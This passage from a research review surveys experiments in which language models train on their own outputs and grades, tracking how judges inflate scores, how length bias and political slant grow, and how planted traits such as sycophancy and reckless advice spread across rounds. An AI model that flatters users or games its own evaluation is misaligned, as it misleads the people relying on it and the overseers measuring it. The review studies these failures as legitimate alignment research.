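The formula assumes that each round's noise averages to zero, which isn't true of a judge with a steady preference. The last two columns of the table extend the formula to such a judge, assuming that the original human labels are unbiased and that every model adds the same bias to the labels it writes. Random error is in multiples of the first model's error, and bias is in multiples of the bias that one model adds.

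| Training labels in each round | Random error, round 10 | Random error, round 100 | Bias, round 10 | Bias, round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 10 | 100 | 9 | 99 |
| Latest model only, growing batch | about 2.9 | about 5.2 | 9 | 99 |
| Human labels and all later batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Keeping the old labels stops random error from growing but only slows the growth of error from a constant bias. Collecting more labels from the latest model does not reduce the bias.

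Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Test loss rose when each model's stories replaced the previous data, and it stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated alongside it. In a similar experiment with images of faces, accumulation only slowed the rise in error, and less common details such as glasses disappeared. None of these experiments had a judge, and the researchers left human filtering of generated data to future work.

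*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) examines accumulation for a much wider class of models. Each model is the best fit to all the data so far, then adds *n* samples of its own. The paper proves that every model can stay close to the true distribution even as the share of real data approaches zero. The required *n* grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each new batch is an unfiltered sample from the latest model, so it shifts the next fit by zero on average, and the shifts largely cancel over many rounds. A judge that selects among the samples would remove that property, so the proof does not extend to a labeling loop with a biased judge.

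The proof also requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in a model's parameters makes only a small change in its outputs. Barzilai and Shamir show that without smoothness, a loop can fail almost immediately even when all the original data stay in the training set. In their example, the first model is almost perfect but puts a tiny probability on values that never occur in the real data. In about one run in five, at least one of its *n* samples has such a value. Fitting that stray sample with a narrow spike then improves the second model's training objective so much that the model ends up far from the truth. More data doesn't help, because for any *n* they can construct a family of models that fails this way.

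They acknowledge that such examples are artificial and think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. So they disagree with the more optimistic results only on a narrow point. Keeping the old data protects well-behaved models, but it isn't enough in every case.

### Selection by a fixed judge

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) adds selection back into the loop. A model generates *K* samples, and a curator picks one, favoring higher rewards according to the Bradley-Terry model extended to *K* options. The next model trains only on the picked samples, without access to the reward or the rejected samples, so the process looks like plain imitation.

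Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on curated samples of its own output is a form of preference optimization. When the curator chooses from a large number of samples *K*, each round multiplies the probability of every sample by e^r and rescales, where *r* is the sample's reward. After *t* rounds, the result is the same as one run of RLHF from the original model with a penalty strength of 1/t. If the curator's reward is 0.1 higher for samples with headings, the odds of headings are multiplied by 1.1 after one round and by 2.7 after ten. The effective penalty for moving away from the original model therefore weakens with every round, even though nobody has chosen to weaken it.

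The average reward rises in each round by an amount that depends on how much rewards still vary among the model's samples. In the limit, that variation vanishes and the model produces only the highest-reward samples that the first model could produce. The process has no tipping point because the curator's standard never changes. It converges on what the curator favors, whether the curator is good or biased.

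The title's claim about human preferences therefore depends on the reward reflecting human preferences. In an image experiment, a classifier curated the images, and the reward was its confidence in its best guess about what each image showed. The reward wasn't meant to favor any type of image, but the classifier was more confident about some types than others, and the mix of types became more uneven over successive rounds. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

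Real data also provably limit how far the model can move from its starting point, but the theorem applies only if the curated share of the training data is below 1/K, where K is the number of answers the curator chooses from. That means less than half the data when the curator picks from pairs, and less than a quarter when it picks the best of four. The theorem therefore gives no limit for a loop that trains mostly on AI-selected answers.

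### Conditions for self-correction

None of these proofs covers a loop in which the judge changes, selects answers and keeps its old labels, but together they suggest three conditions under which errors should shrink.

The starting judge must be better than chance on each kind of item, and high average accuracy doesn't ensure this. Suppose, in the three-judge illustration, that judges are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy starts at 80% and goes to 85%, 86%, 84% and 82% over the next four rounds. By round six it is back at 80%, but the judge is now right on nearly every item of the first kind and wrong on nearly every item of the second. A developer who stopped after two rounds would report an improvement, although accuracy on the harder fifth had already fallen from 40% to 28%.

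The loop must also retain enough original data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's output, and proves that both stabilize if the share of real data in every round is above a threshold. But a stable model can still be wrong, and a small share of real data may do little against a curator whose selections make the model worse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model when an adversary did the selecting. The retained labels also cannot correct errors that they contain themselves.

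Repeated relabeling removes errors only if the errors are at least partly independent, both among the judges who vote on one item and across the items in a batch. Taking labels from a second model helps only if that model makes different mistakes, which becomes less likely when the two models learn from each other. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, extra human curation of one model's data raised that model's score whether the link between the two models was weak or strong. It raised the other model's score when the link was weak but lowered it when the link was strong.

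## Training experiments in which a model scores its own answers

Several research teams have tested the labeling loop directly by having one model write answers, grade them and train on its own grades. Their runs lasted two to five rounds and used models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### The first self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained only to predict text. Their human data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote several answers to the same prompt and ranked them. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers to train the model to follow instructions. Open Assistant has no written gradings to teach a model to grade, so they had the instruction-trained model grade the ranked answers, giving a short justification and a score out of five. They kept only the gradings whose scores matched the human order, and discarded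 some of those with a score of 4, which the model gave most often. This left 1,630 grading examples.

The model trained on both sets was the first of three. In each round, a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times against a rubric that awards up to five points, and the researchers formed preference pairs as in the basil example. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced the second model, and DPO on 6,942 new pairs produced the third. Each model began from its predecessor's weights.

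| Measure | Instruction data only | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Perfect scores that went to people's top answer | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Prompts with all answers in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | not reported | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
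| Average answer length, in characters | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The second and third models were trained on no new grading examples, yet their agreement with people rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a matter of following instructions, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. The 1,630 grading examples from the human data had raised agreement by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 more. The wording of the rubric had a larger effect than either. With an earlier version, which described five quality levels instead of adding up points, the instruction-trained model agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% under the final version.

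The two gains in agreement, of 1.7 and 1.3 points, are also close in size to the sampling noise. The test used 541 held-out grading examples. If each is one graded answer, they cover about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, which gives each percentage a standard error of nearly two points. Testing all the models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to settle whether the judge improved in both rounds.

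The row on perfect scores most closely matches the loop, which uses the top-scoring answer as the preferred half of a pair. Prompts in the test had 2.85 answers on average, so an answer picked at random would be people's favorite about 35% of the time. Answers that the third model scored as perfect were the favorite 43% of the time, slightly less often than for the second model.

### Other models in the loop

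Yuan and colleagues used judgments from Claude 2, a separate model from another company, to decide when to stop each round of training. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest version's answers with those of the version before on 253 validation prompts. The loop might have behaved differently if the model's own judgments had determined when to stop.

GPT-4 did most of the final scoring. On 256 test prompts, it rated the second model's answer better than the first's 55.5% of the time and worse 11.7% of the time; the rest were ties. The third model beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 shares the training judge's bias toward long answers, its scoring rewards the same bias that the loop might be amplifying.

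In a much smaller human evaluation, the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and a majority of three people decided each comparison. Later models beat a baseline trained only on the human-written answers by wider margins, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. But with 50 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and people, like GPT-4, can favor long answers.

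Scores on tests with an answer key, by contrast, mostly fell. Between the first model and the third, accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 72.4% on ARC-Easy (school science questions), from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K (math word problems), and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions (factual queries). It stayed at about 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues consider these scores roughly maintained. They note that several of the multiple-choice tests measure which option the model assigns the highest probability instead of what it would write, but that doesn't explain the drops on GSM8K and Natural Questions. They also note that training on human feedback caused similar losses in earlier work, so the declines may not be specific to self-grading.

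### Training the judge as well

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds training for the judge itself. The team first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model that already followed instructions, on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer eleven times, or 385,000 gradings per round. The average grades determined the preference pairs, as before.

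To build training data for the judge, the team selected, for each prompt, the answer whose eleven scores varied most. The same model, now acting as a meta-judge, used the rubric to compare every pair of gradings of that answer in both orders and chose the more accurate one each time. The team weighted the results to offset any preference for the first or second position, then converted the wins into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The highest-rated and lowest-rated gradings formed a preference pair, and the team used DPO to train the model on these pairs and the pairs of answers.

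The meta-judge deteriorated after one round, choosing the higher-scoring grading 97.68% of the time, up from 63.04%. Its choices then gave almost no information about accuracy beyond which score was higher. DPO on those choices teaches the judge to give higher scores, which would explain why its average score rose above 4.7. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. The team sees some value in these finer distinctions but acknowledges that scores near the maximum made answers harder to tell apart.

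Position bias also grew, with the share of comparisons in which the meta-judge preferred the grading it read first rising from 43.9% to 68.1%. When both gradings gave the same score, that share rose from 47.8% to 87.8%, so order decided most of those cases. The team trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds and trained only its answering in the last two, and it names position bias as an obstacle to further improvement in the third round.

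The next table compares this method with the original self-rewarding method on the same starting model. Both used a length correction, described below. The win rate is again how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer answers. Human agreement is the share of Open Assistant answer pairs that the judge ranks as people did.

| Point in training | Win rate, with judge training | Human agreement, with judge training | Win rate, without | Human agreement, without |
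|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 63.0% |
| Round 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% | 30.4% | 64.1% |
| Round 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% | 34.9% | 60.2% |
| Round 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% | 35.5% | 61.5% |

With judge training, agreement with people first dropped, then peaked in the second round, and then returned to its starting level. The test had only 190 prompts, so swings of three or four points could be partly chance. The win rate still rose in every round. The policy may have learned from a mediocre judge because many of the judge's errors canceled out, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes on mathematics problems. Alternatively, GPT-4 may reward some of the same features as the judge. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

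The team also compared the judge's preferences with GPT-4's on pairs of answers the judge had picked as best and worst. Excluding ties, the two agreed on 72.3% of pairs in round two with judge training and 60.0% without it. By round four, they agreed on 79.3% with judge training and 78.4% without it, so the original method had nearly caught up.

### Answers that keep getting longer

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the length of answers grew by 42% in the first round of self-training and by 64% in the second. They acknowledge that length may account for part of their models' success, and AlpacaEval did not yet offer an adjustment for length. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a smaller model, and reported the win rate with and without the adjustment.

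| Point in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The model improved in every round on the raw measure, but on the length-controlled measure it improved once and then lost most of that gain while its answers kept getting longer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that length bias may have produced a false improvement. A rising raw win rate is therefore weak evidence that a self-rewarding loop is improving a model, though the same thing may not have happened with Llama 2 70B, which was much larger and probably a better judge.

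*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* limited the growth in answer length by changing how it picked preference pairs. It preferred the shortest answer among those scoring close to the highest, rather than the highest-scoring answer, and rejected the longest among those scoring close to the lowest. The parameter ρ sets how close a score must be, as a fraction of the distance between the top and bottom scores.

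In the basil example, the scores ran from 2.33 for answer D to 4.67 for C, the page with headings. With ρ at 0.4, any answer within 0.93 points of the top score counts as equally good. That includes A, the two correct sentences that most people would have picked. Since A is shorter than C, the training pair becomes A over D. With ρ at 0.1, the margin is only 0.23 points, so A falls outside it and C is chosen as before. The method can therefore undo a length bias only when the margin is at least as wide as the extra score given for length.

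The team had to widen the margin, ρ, during training. In the first round it used no margin and only dropped pairs whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters. It then set ρ to 0.32 for two rounds and 0.4 for the last. In that fourth round, a ρ of 0.3 would have produced answers averaging 2,127 characters, up from 2,064 the round before, while 0.4 brought the average down to 2,003. The meta-judge also preferred wordy gradings, so the team discarded pairs in which the preferred grading was too long. These corrections worked, but people chose them round by round and decided when to stop training, so the run doesn't show what a loop would do without supervision.

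Correcting for length also lowered the raw win rate, so a developer who looked only at that score would have switched the correction off. When the team applied the original method with no margin in its fourth round, the raw win rate was 36.1% and the length-controlled rate was 34.7%. With ρ at 0.3, the raw rate fell to 32.0% and the length-controlled rate rose to 35.8%.

All of these loops used continual training, and Yuan and colleagues didn't run a version in which their first model judged both rounds. The growth in length could therefore come from a judge whose standards were changing, from a steady bias that accumulated in the policy's weights, or from both.

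### Comparing each judge with its predecessor

A judge that must choose between two equally good answers still records one as better. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) traces the errors of self-rewarding loops to this overconfidence. It describes each round as two steps that reduce the same DPO loss. The labeling step keeps the weights fixed and marks whichever answer the current model already ranks higher, because that label gives the lowest loss. The learning step keeps the labels fixed and adjusts the weights to fit them.

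According to the proof, the loss must settle at some value because neither step can raise it. But the proof treats the answers as fixed, although the policy writes new ones in every round. The loss also measures only how well the model fits its own labels, so a confidently wrong model can have a low loss.

CREAM used models of about 7 billion parameters, which graded poorly when prompted to act as judges. It therefore used the reward model implicit in a DPO-trained policy, scoring each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the initial model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses the current model's probability alone. The CREAM score favors whatever training has already made more likely. If the first round made headings more common, answers with headings score higher in the second round, and the next update makes headings more common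 still.

The remedy is to check whether the previous round's model would have ranked the answers the same way. Each prompt has five answers and so ten pairs. If the two models order eight of those pairs alike, the consistency rate C is 0.8. CREAM averages C over all prompts and then trains on every preference pair in both directions, with weight C on the original label and 1 − C on the reversed one:

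loss = C × (DPO loss for "best beats worst") + (1 − C) × (DPO loss for "worst beats best")

With C at 0.8, the model fits the data best when it gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, which is a reward gap of 1.39. Training on ordinary labels would keep widening the gap without limit. At a C of 0.5, the model learns no preference from the pairs, and below that the update favors the answer that the judge ranked lower. Because C is one average for the whole round, clear pairs and doubtful ones get the same weight. CREAM therefore restrains each round's training but doesn't filter out individual bad labels.

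After one round of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3, the new model and its predecessor ordered only 39% of answer pairs the same way, below the 50% expected by chance. They agreed on both the best and the worst of the five answers for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% for two random rankings. Under CREAM, the models ordered 73% of pairs the same way after one round and 92% after two. Some of that rise is probably mechanical, because softer labels change the model less, so it ranks answers more like its predecessor.

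The team tested accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions with known answers. It also ran, as an upper bound, a version in which an external reward model labeled the answers with help from the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model and source of labels | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, own labels | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
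| Llama 2, own labels with CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2, external labels | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3, own labels | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, own labels with CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, external labels | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

The weaker model, Llama 2, lost nine points in two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, while the score of the stronger one, Llama 3, barely changed. A tipping point would produce this pattern, but two models are too few to establish one, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 differ in many other ways. CREAM prevented the loss and raised Llama 3's score by about three points. The paper also extends some runs by three rounds and reports that the regularization helped keep the model from deteriorating.

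CREAM would not catch a mistake that a judge repeated in every round, because the judge would be perfectly consistent and its labels would keep their full strength. Even with CREAM, the models ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. Llama 2 scored higher after the first round on four of the five tests when an external reward model replaced the previous round's model in the comparison. Llama 3 showed no clear pattern, which suggests that a model's agreement with its previous round is more useful when the model is already good.

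### Two judges in one model

A model trained with DPO can score an answer in two ways. It can grade the answer when prompted, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, or it can use the reward model implied by its probabilities, as in CREAM. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods in a self-rewarding loop on Mistral-7B and found that the methods picked different winners in 48% to 52% of pairs in each of three rounds, about as often as expected by chance.

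On pairs that the model had just trained on, the DPO reward mostly reproduces the labels from the previous round, so the disagreement there suggests that the current judge contradicts about half of those labels. Zhou and colleagues consider that the judge may have improved and its old labels were wrong, or that it may never have been reliable. A separate test supports the second explanation. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the prompted judge was right about 50% of the time with Mistral-7B, which is no better than chance, and 60% with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

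Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, trains the model so that its two scores agree, and uses a pair for DPO only if both scores pick the same winner. It also averages the judge's verdict over four versions of the prompt and, in later rounds, subtracts a penalty for length. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding left it almost unchanged at 10.7%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. When the two scores agreed on a RewardBench pair, they were right more often than either was alone.

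Answers on Mistral-7B still doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters. Requiring agreement removes errors found in only one of the two scores, but Zhou and colleagues note that both kinds of score tend to be higher for longer answers. The length penalty had little effect, since removing it from the final round raised the average length only to 2,083 characters. The length-controlled win rate improved, so the gain is unlikely to have come from length alone, but GPT-4 was the only evaluator on that benchmark, and the researchers report no human comparison.

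### When a model's answers become alike

Preference training needs pairs in which one answer is noticeably better. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how that difference changes when Llama 3.1 8B trains on its own grades. They used the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, to score the preferred and rejected answers throughout. Over four rounds, the gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

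The researchers think the model stops learning because preference training makes its answers less varied. As the model gets better at avoiding bad answers, even its worst attempts look like its best. When the two answers in a pair are nearly the same, the update toward the preferred one nearly cancels the update away from the rejected one.

A stalled loop does not amplify errors quickly, but as the difference in quality between answers shrinks, a fixed bias has more influence over the remaining labels. Suppose the average difference falls from 1.8 points in the first round to 0.2 in the fourth, and the judge gives long answers an extra half point. Length would rarely overturn a real difference in quality in the first round, but it would decide many of the pairs by the fourth.

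Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers by looking for worse rejected answers and better preferred ones. It generates answers from both the current model and the initial one, has the current model score them all, and usually takes the rejected answer from whichever model produced the lowest score. It then trains a temporary copy of the model on these pairs and has the copy answer the same prompts. If the copy's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the preferred answer in the final training pair. This doubles the training in each round, so the paper compares two rounds with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, it scored 54.4%, which was 2.7 points above the best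 self-rewarding model.

This method restores the learning signal, but the current model still does all the scoring, so nothing checks whether its judgments are right. The method may also reinforce changes that training has already made. If the initial model wrote short, plain answers and the current one writes long ones with headings, many pairs will teach the model to move further from its starting style. Roe and colleagues saw traits grow with similar pairs.

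Experiments that run for only a few rounds can miss a later plateau or decline. In Zhou and colleagues' run on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate of ordinary self-rewarding peaked after one round. In the CREAM team's runs, Llama 3's accuracy on its own labels also peaked after one round. The Meta-Rewarding judge's agreement with people peaked after two. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-training, when most of their measures were still rising. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, but their run was too short to show when, or whether the judge would then get worse.

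## Experiments that follow one bias or trait through many rounds

In the self-rewarding experiments, answer length, accuracy and the judge all changed together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any single bias. Other researchers picked one measurable trait, such as a political slant or a tendency to see events as lucky, and followed it from round to round. Few of these experiments include a judge. In most, the models either imitate text that their predecessors wrote or train on preferences that the researchers fixed in advance, so the results mainly show how repeated training changes a bias when no judge adds its own.

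### Planting a trait in a model

Roe and colleagues scored more than 1,000 models in the broadest of these studies. They introduced seven traits: "bliss" (a mystical, gushing tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which in their data meant reckless advice such as putting a whole bonus into one startup. For each trait, they fine-tuned a seed model on a small set of AI-written examples. They then had it answer ordinary questions about work, health and life decisions, and trained the next model on those answers. Because this was reset training, a trait could pass to the next model only through the text.

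GPT-4o-mini scored every model on 12 questions per trait. It never trained on the loop's output, so its scoring could not inflate as the Meta-Rewarding judge's did.

Under supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce its predecessor's answers, traits mostly faded or held steady, and the exceptions depended on small details. A Qwen3-4B model seeded with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious when later rounds used 30 or 40 answers each. With 26 seed examples, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round. With larger rounds of 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and in longer runs it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

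A second method used free-form documents instead of answers, which is closer to how models encounter AI-written text during their original training. Each document began with a neutral opening, such as a headline about a science competition. Traits amplified in 12 of 270 runs, of which five involved bliss, five the Nvidia pessimism and two misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, traits grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

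The researchers also tried to replicate the trait growth under supervised fine-tuning with new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 attempts, and the other traits in 7 of 110. When they also retrained the seed model, growth recurred in 1 of 170 attempts.

That last figure mostly reflects failures to plant the trait in the seed model. For hopelessness, the seed model scored about 5 out of 100 with 14 examples, about 40 with 16, and above 80 with 18. Because the score rises so steeply, a retrained seed model could easily score near the bottom and have no trait to pass on. The 15-point rule also can't count a seed model that starts above 85 as amplifying, because scores stop at 100, and the researchers deliberately included seed models that scored above 80.

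### Preferences that always point the same way

For their DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues imagined a provider that keeps updating a model on feedback from users who like whatever the newest version writes. In each round, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 40 to 160 pairs of answers, always marking the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. No judge compared the answers, so the preferences carried no information about quality.

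Under continual training, bliss grew strongly, superstitious optimism grew or held steady in most configurations, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely moved. This growth was much less fragile than in the text loops and appeared across a wide range of settings. The trait still grew in a variant where the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, which had almost as much of the trait as the latest one. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the newer model needs only slightly more of the trait for it to keep growing, even if the scorer can't detect the difference. Roe and colleagues note that *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren et al.) also found amplification in a DPO experiment on answer length.

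Restarting from the original weights in each round kept superstitious optimism and misanthropy near the original model's level in all but one setup. That setup used a large set of pairs per round and a learning rate that never tapered off, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

The reset runs are a weaker test than they appear. The first 100 pairs hardly changed the trait score, and the score grew in the continual runs because many changes of about that size added up. A reset run discards each change before the next round, so when the changes are small, there is little of the trait to prefer in that round. The exception is more informative because its changes were large enough to measure. Its scores leveled off instead of compounding, but it was a single kind of setup on one small model.

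Two experiments partly separate the effect of carrying weights forward from the effect of DPO. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct continually on its own documents and found no significant growth. They also ran supervised fine-tuning on hopelessness with the weights carried forward, which slightly changed which runs amplified but left the overall pattern the same. For planted traits, carrying the weights forward does not produce reliable growth without a preference signal.

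### Growth at the cost of coherence

Roe and colleagues found that text usually deteriorated as a trait grew. In the supervised run where superstitious optimism nearly reached the maximum score, the answers became mostly strings of lucky emojis. Models that became hopeless apologized over and over. Under DPO, the coherence score fell less, but sentences were very short by the fourth round, and the bliss model wrote brief, repetitive reassurances. In the main set of DPO runs on superstitious optimism, coherence fell severely only in the three that combined many preference pairs with a weak penalty for moving away from the previous model. In further runs on optimism and bliss, high learning rates also made the models quite incoherent.

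Repetition can make this damage hard to detect with perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A phrase repeated twenty times is easy to predict after the first few, so the researchers also measured perplexity on short blocks without the text before them.

The researchers call the trade-off a natural deterrent, because a model that answers in emojis isn't much of a threat. The argument is weaker for traits that leave a model fluent. Their amplified sycophantic models still wrote smooth prose while praising people for maxing out credit cards or stopping their medication. Continual DPO also usually kept coherence scores fairly high, so the researchers consider it the most worrying of their settings. They think sycophancy is a natural candidate to grow in deployed systems, since users may prefer agreeable answers, but they did not include it in their DPO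 experiments.

A judge that rejected incoherent answers and accepted fluent ones could also weaken the deterrent, because the labeling loop would lose its most visible warning sign and keep the trait. None of these experiments tested this.

### Political slant in generated news

An earlier study found much more consistent growth. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used American political news to test GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to Holistic AI's summary, also titled *Bias Amplification*, the model leaned further right with every round of training on its own output. The researchers tried three remedies, including accumulating data across rounds. None stopped the slant from growing, even when it controlled the general loss of quality. The researchers traced the two problems to different groups of neurons, which would explain why fixing one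 didn't fix the other.

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with newer models and compared continual with reset training. "Performative" means that a deployed model changes the data it later receives. If it serves one group of users better, that group sends more prompts and makes up more of the next training set. The researchers simulated this by cutting the share of left-leaning articles on a fixed schedule, from 40% to 22% over three rounds.

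In each round, a model read part of a news article and wrote the next 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The next model trained on 5,000 of these continuations. To measure slant, a separate classifier labeled continuations of 1,000 held-out articles as left- or right-leaning. Half of those articles came from each side, so an unbiased model's continuations should split about 50/50. The paper's text and data table differ on which side supplied 3,000 of the first 5,000 articles, but the stated 40% starting share for the left implies it was the right.

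The table gives the right-leaning share for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training text and weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, continual | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Model-written, reset | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Human-written, continual | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Human-written, reset | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

The two model-written runs were close after one round. In the next two rounds, the reset run gained 2.6 and 0.1 points, while the continual run gained 4.9 and 3.2. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the size of the test, so the final difference of 6.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance in the test sample, though repeating the training might give a different result. Slant also rose on human-written text, as expected when right-leaning articles fill more of each training set. Beyond that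 rise, the model's own text added about 12 points under continual training and 4 under reset training.

The simulated change in users explains little of the growth. In runs with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the left's share of prompts shrank, and to 74.6% when the left's share stayed fixed. It reached 70.6% when the loop reused the same prompts in every round. Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that user feedback speeds up the bias, but in these runs the bias grew at least as much with fresh prompts and an unchanged user mix.

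The first jump appears even when most of the training text comes from another model. When about a fifth of the text came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and the rest from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen's right-leaning share rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in one round of continual training, then fell to 67.4% by the third. When half the text was Qwen's own, the share kept rising, to 71.8%. Only the later growth therefore seems to depend on how much of the training text is the model's own.

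The researchers also tested accumulation, or keeping the old data. They cite a 2024 version of the GPT-2 study as showing that this could bring slant back toward neutral. In their own news runs, it generally slowed the rise without reversing it, and it did not help under continual training with Llama 2 7B.

In a preliminary experiment, they then replaced imitation with DPO and ranked the continuations in each preference pair only by fluency, as scored by a gibberish detector. Over three rounds the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3% under continual training and to 62.5% under reset training, while fluency improved. The researchers suggest that learning to prefer coherent text also leads to more balanced text.

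A simpler explanation is that fluency has little to do with politics, so these pairs did not consistently favor the right or left. In the DPO runs by Roe and colleagues, the preferred answer had more of the trait in round after round. Continual DPO therefore seems to amplify a bias only when the preferences favor it consistently. A judge that adds half a point to every long answer consistently favors length, but it might not affect the model's political bias.

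### Biases that grow despite a reset

Reset training does not always stop growth. GPT-2 did not level off, even though, according to Wang, Cai and colleagues, fine-tuning in that study started again from the base model in every round. Guo and colleagues found an even clearer exception in grammar. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten rounds on 50,000 passages per round, always from the same base weights, and repeated each condition with five random seeds.

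English verbs became steadily more regular. On a fixed set of test verbs, regular forms made up 62% in the original text and 87% after ten rounds. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third round, while the common form "went" mostly survived to the tenth. German and Turkish text also became more regular. Rare sentence patterns also lost more variety than common ones. Measured by entropy, the rarest quarter of the patterns kept 32% of their original variety, and the most common quarter kept 88%.

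The researchers also measured how closely the structure of a sentence follows its meaning, using a score that is higher when sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. In text from Llama 2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three rounds and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. To test whether the early rise came only from training cleaning up inconsistencies in human writing, they started other chains from text generated by an artificial grammar with no irregular forms. The score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

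The rise in the control is weak evidence because it is smaller than the 0.04 range between random seeds in round ten of the main experiment. The endpoints are more convincing, since chains that began from very different text finished at 0.31 and 0.33, as iterated learning theory predicts for learners that share a prior.

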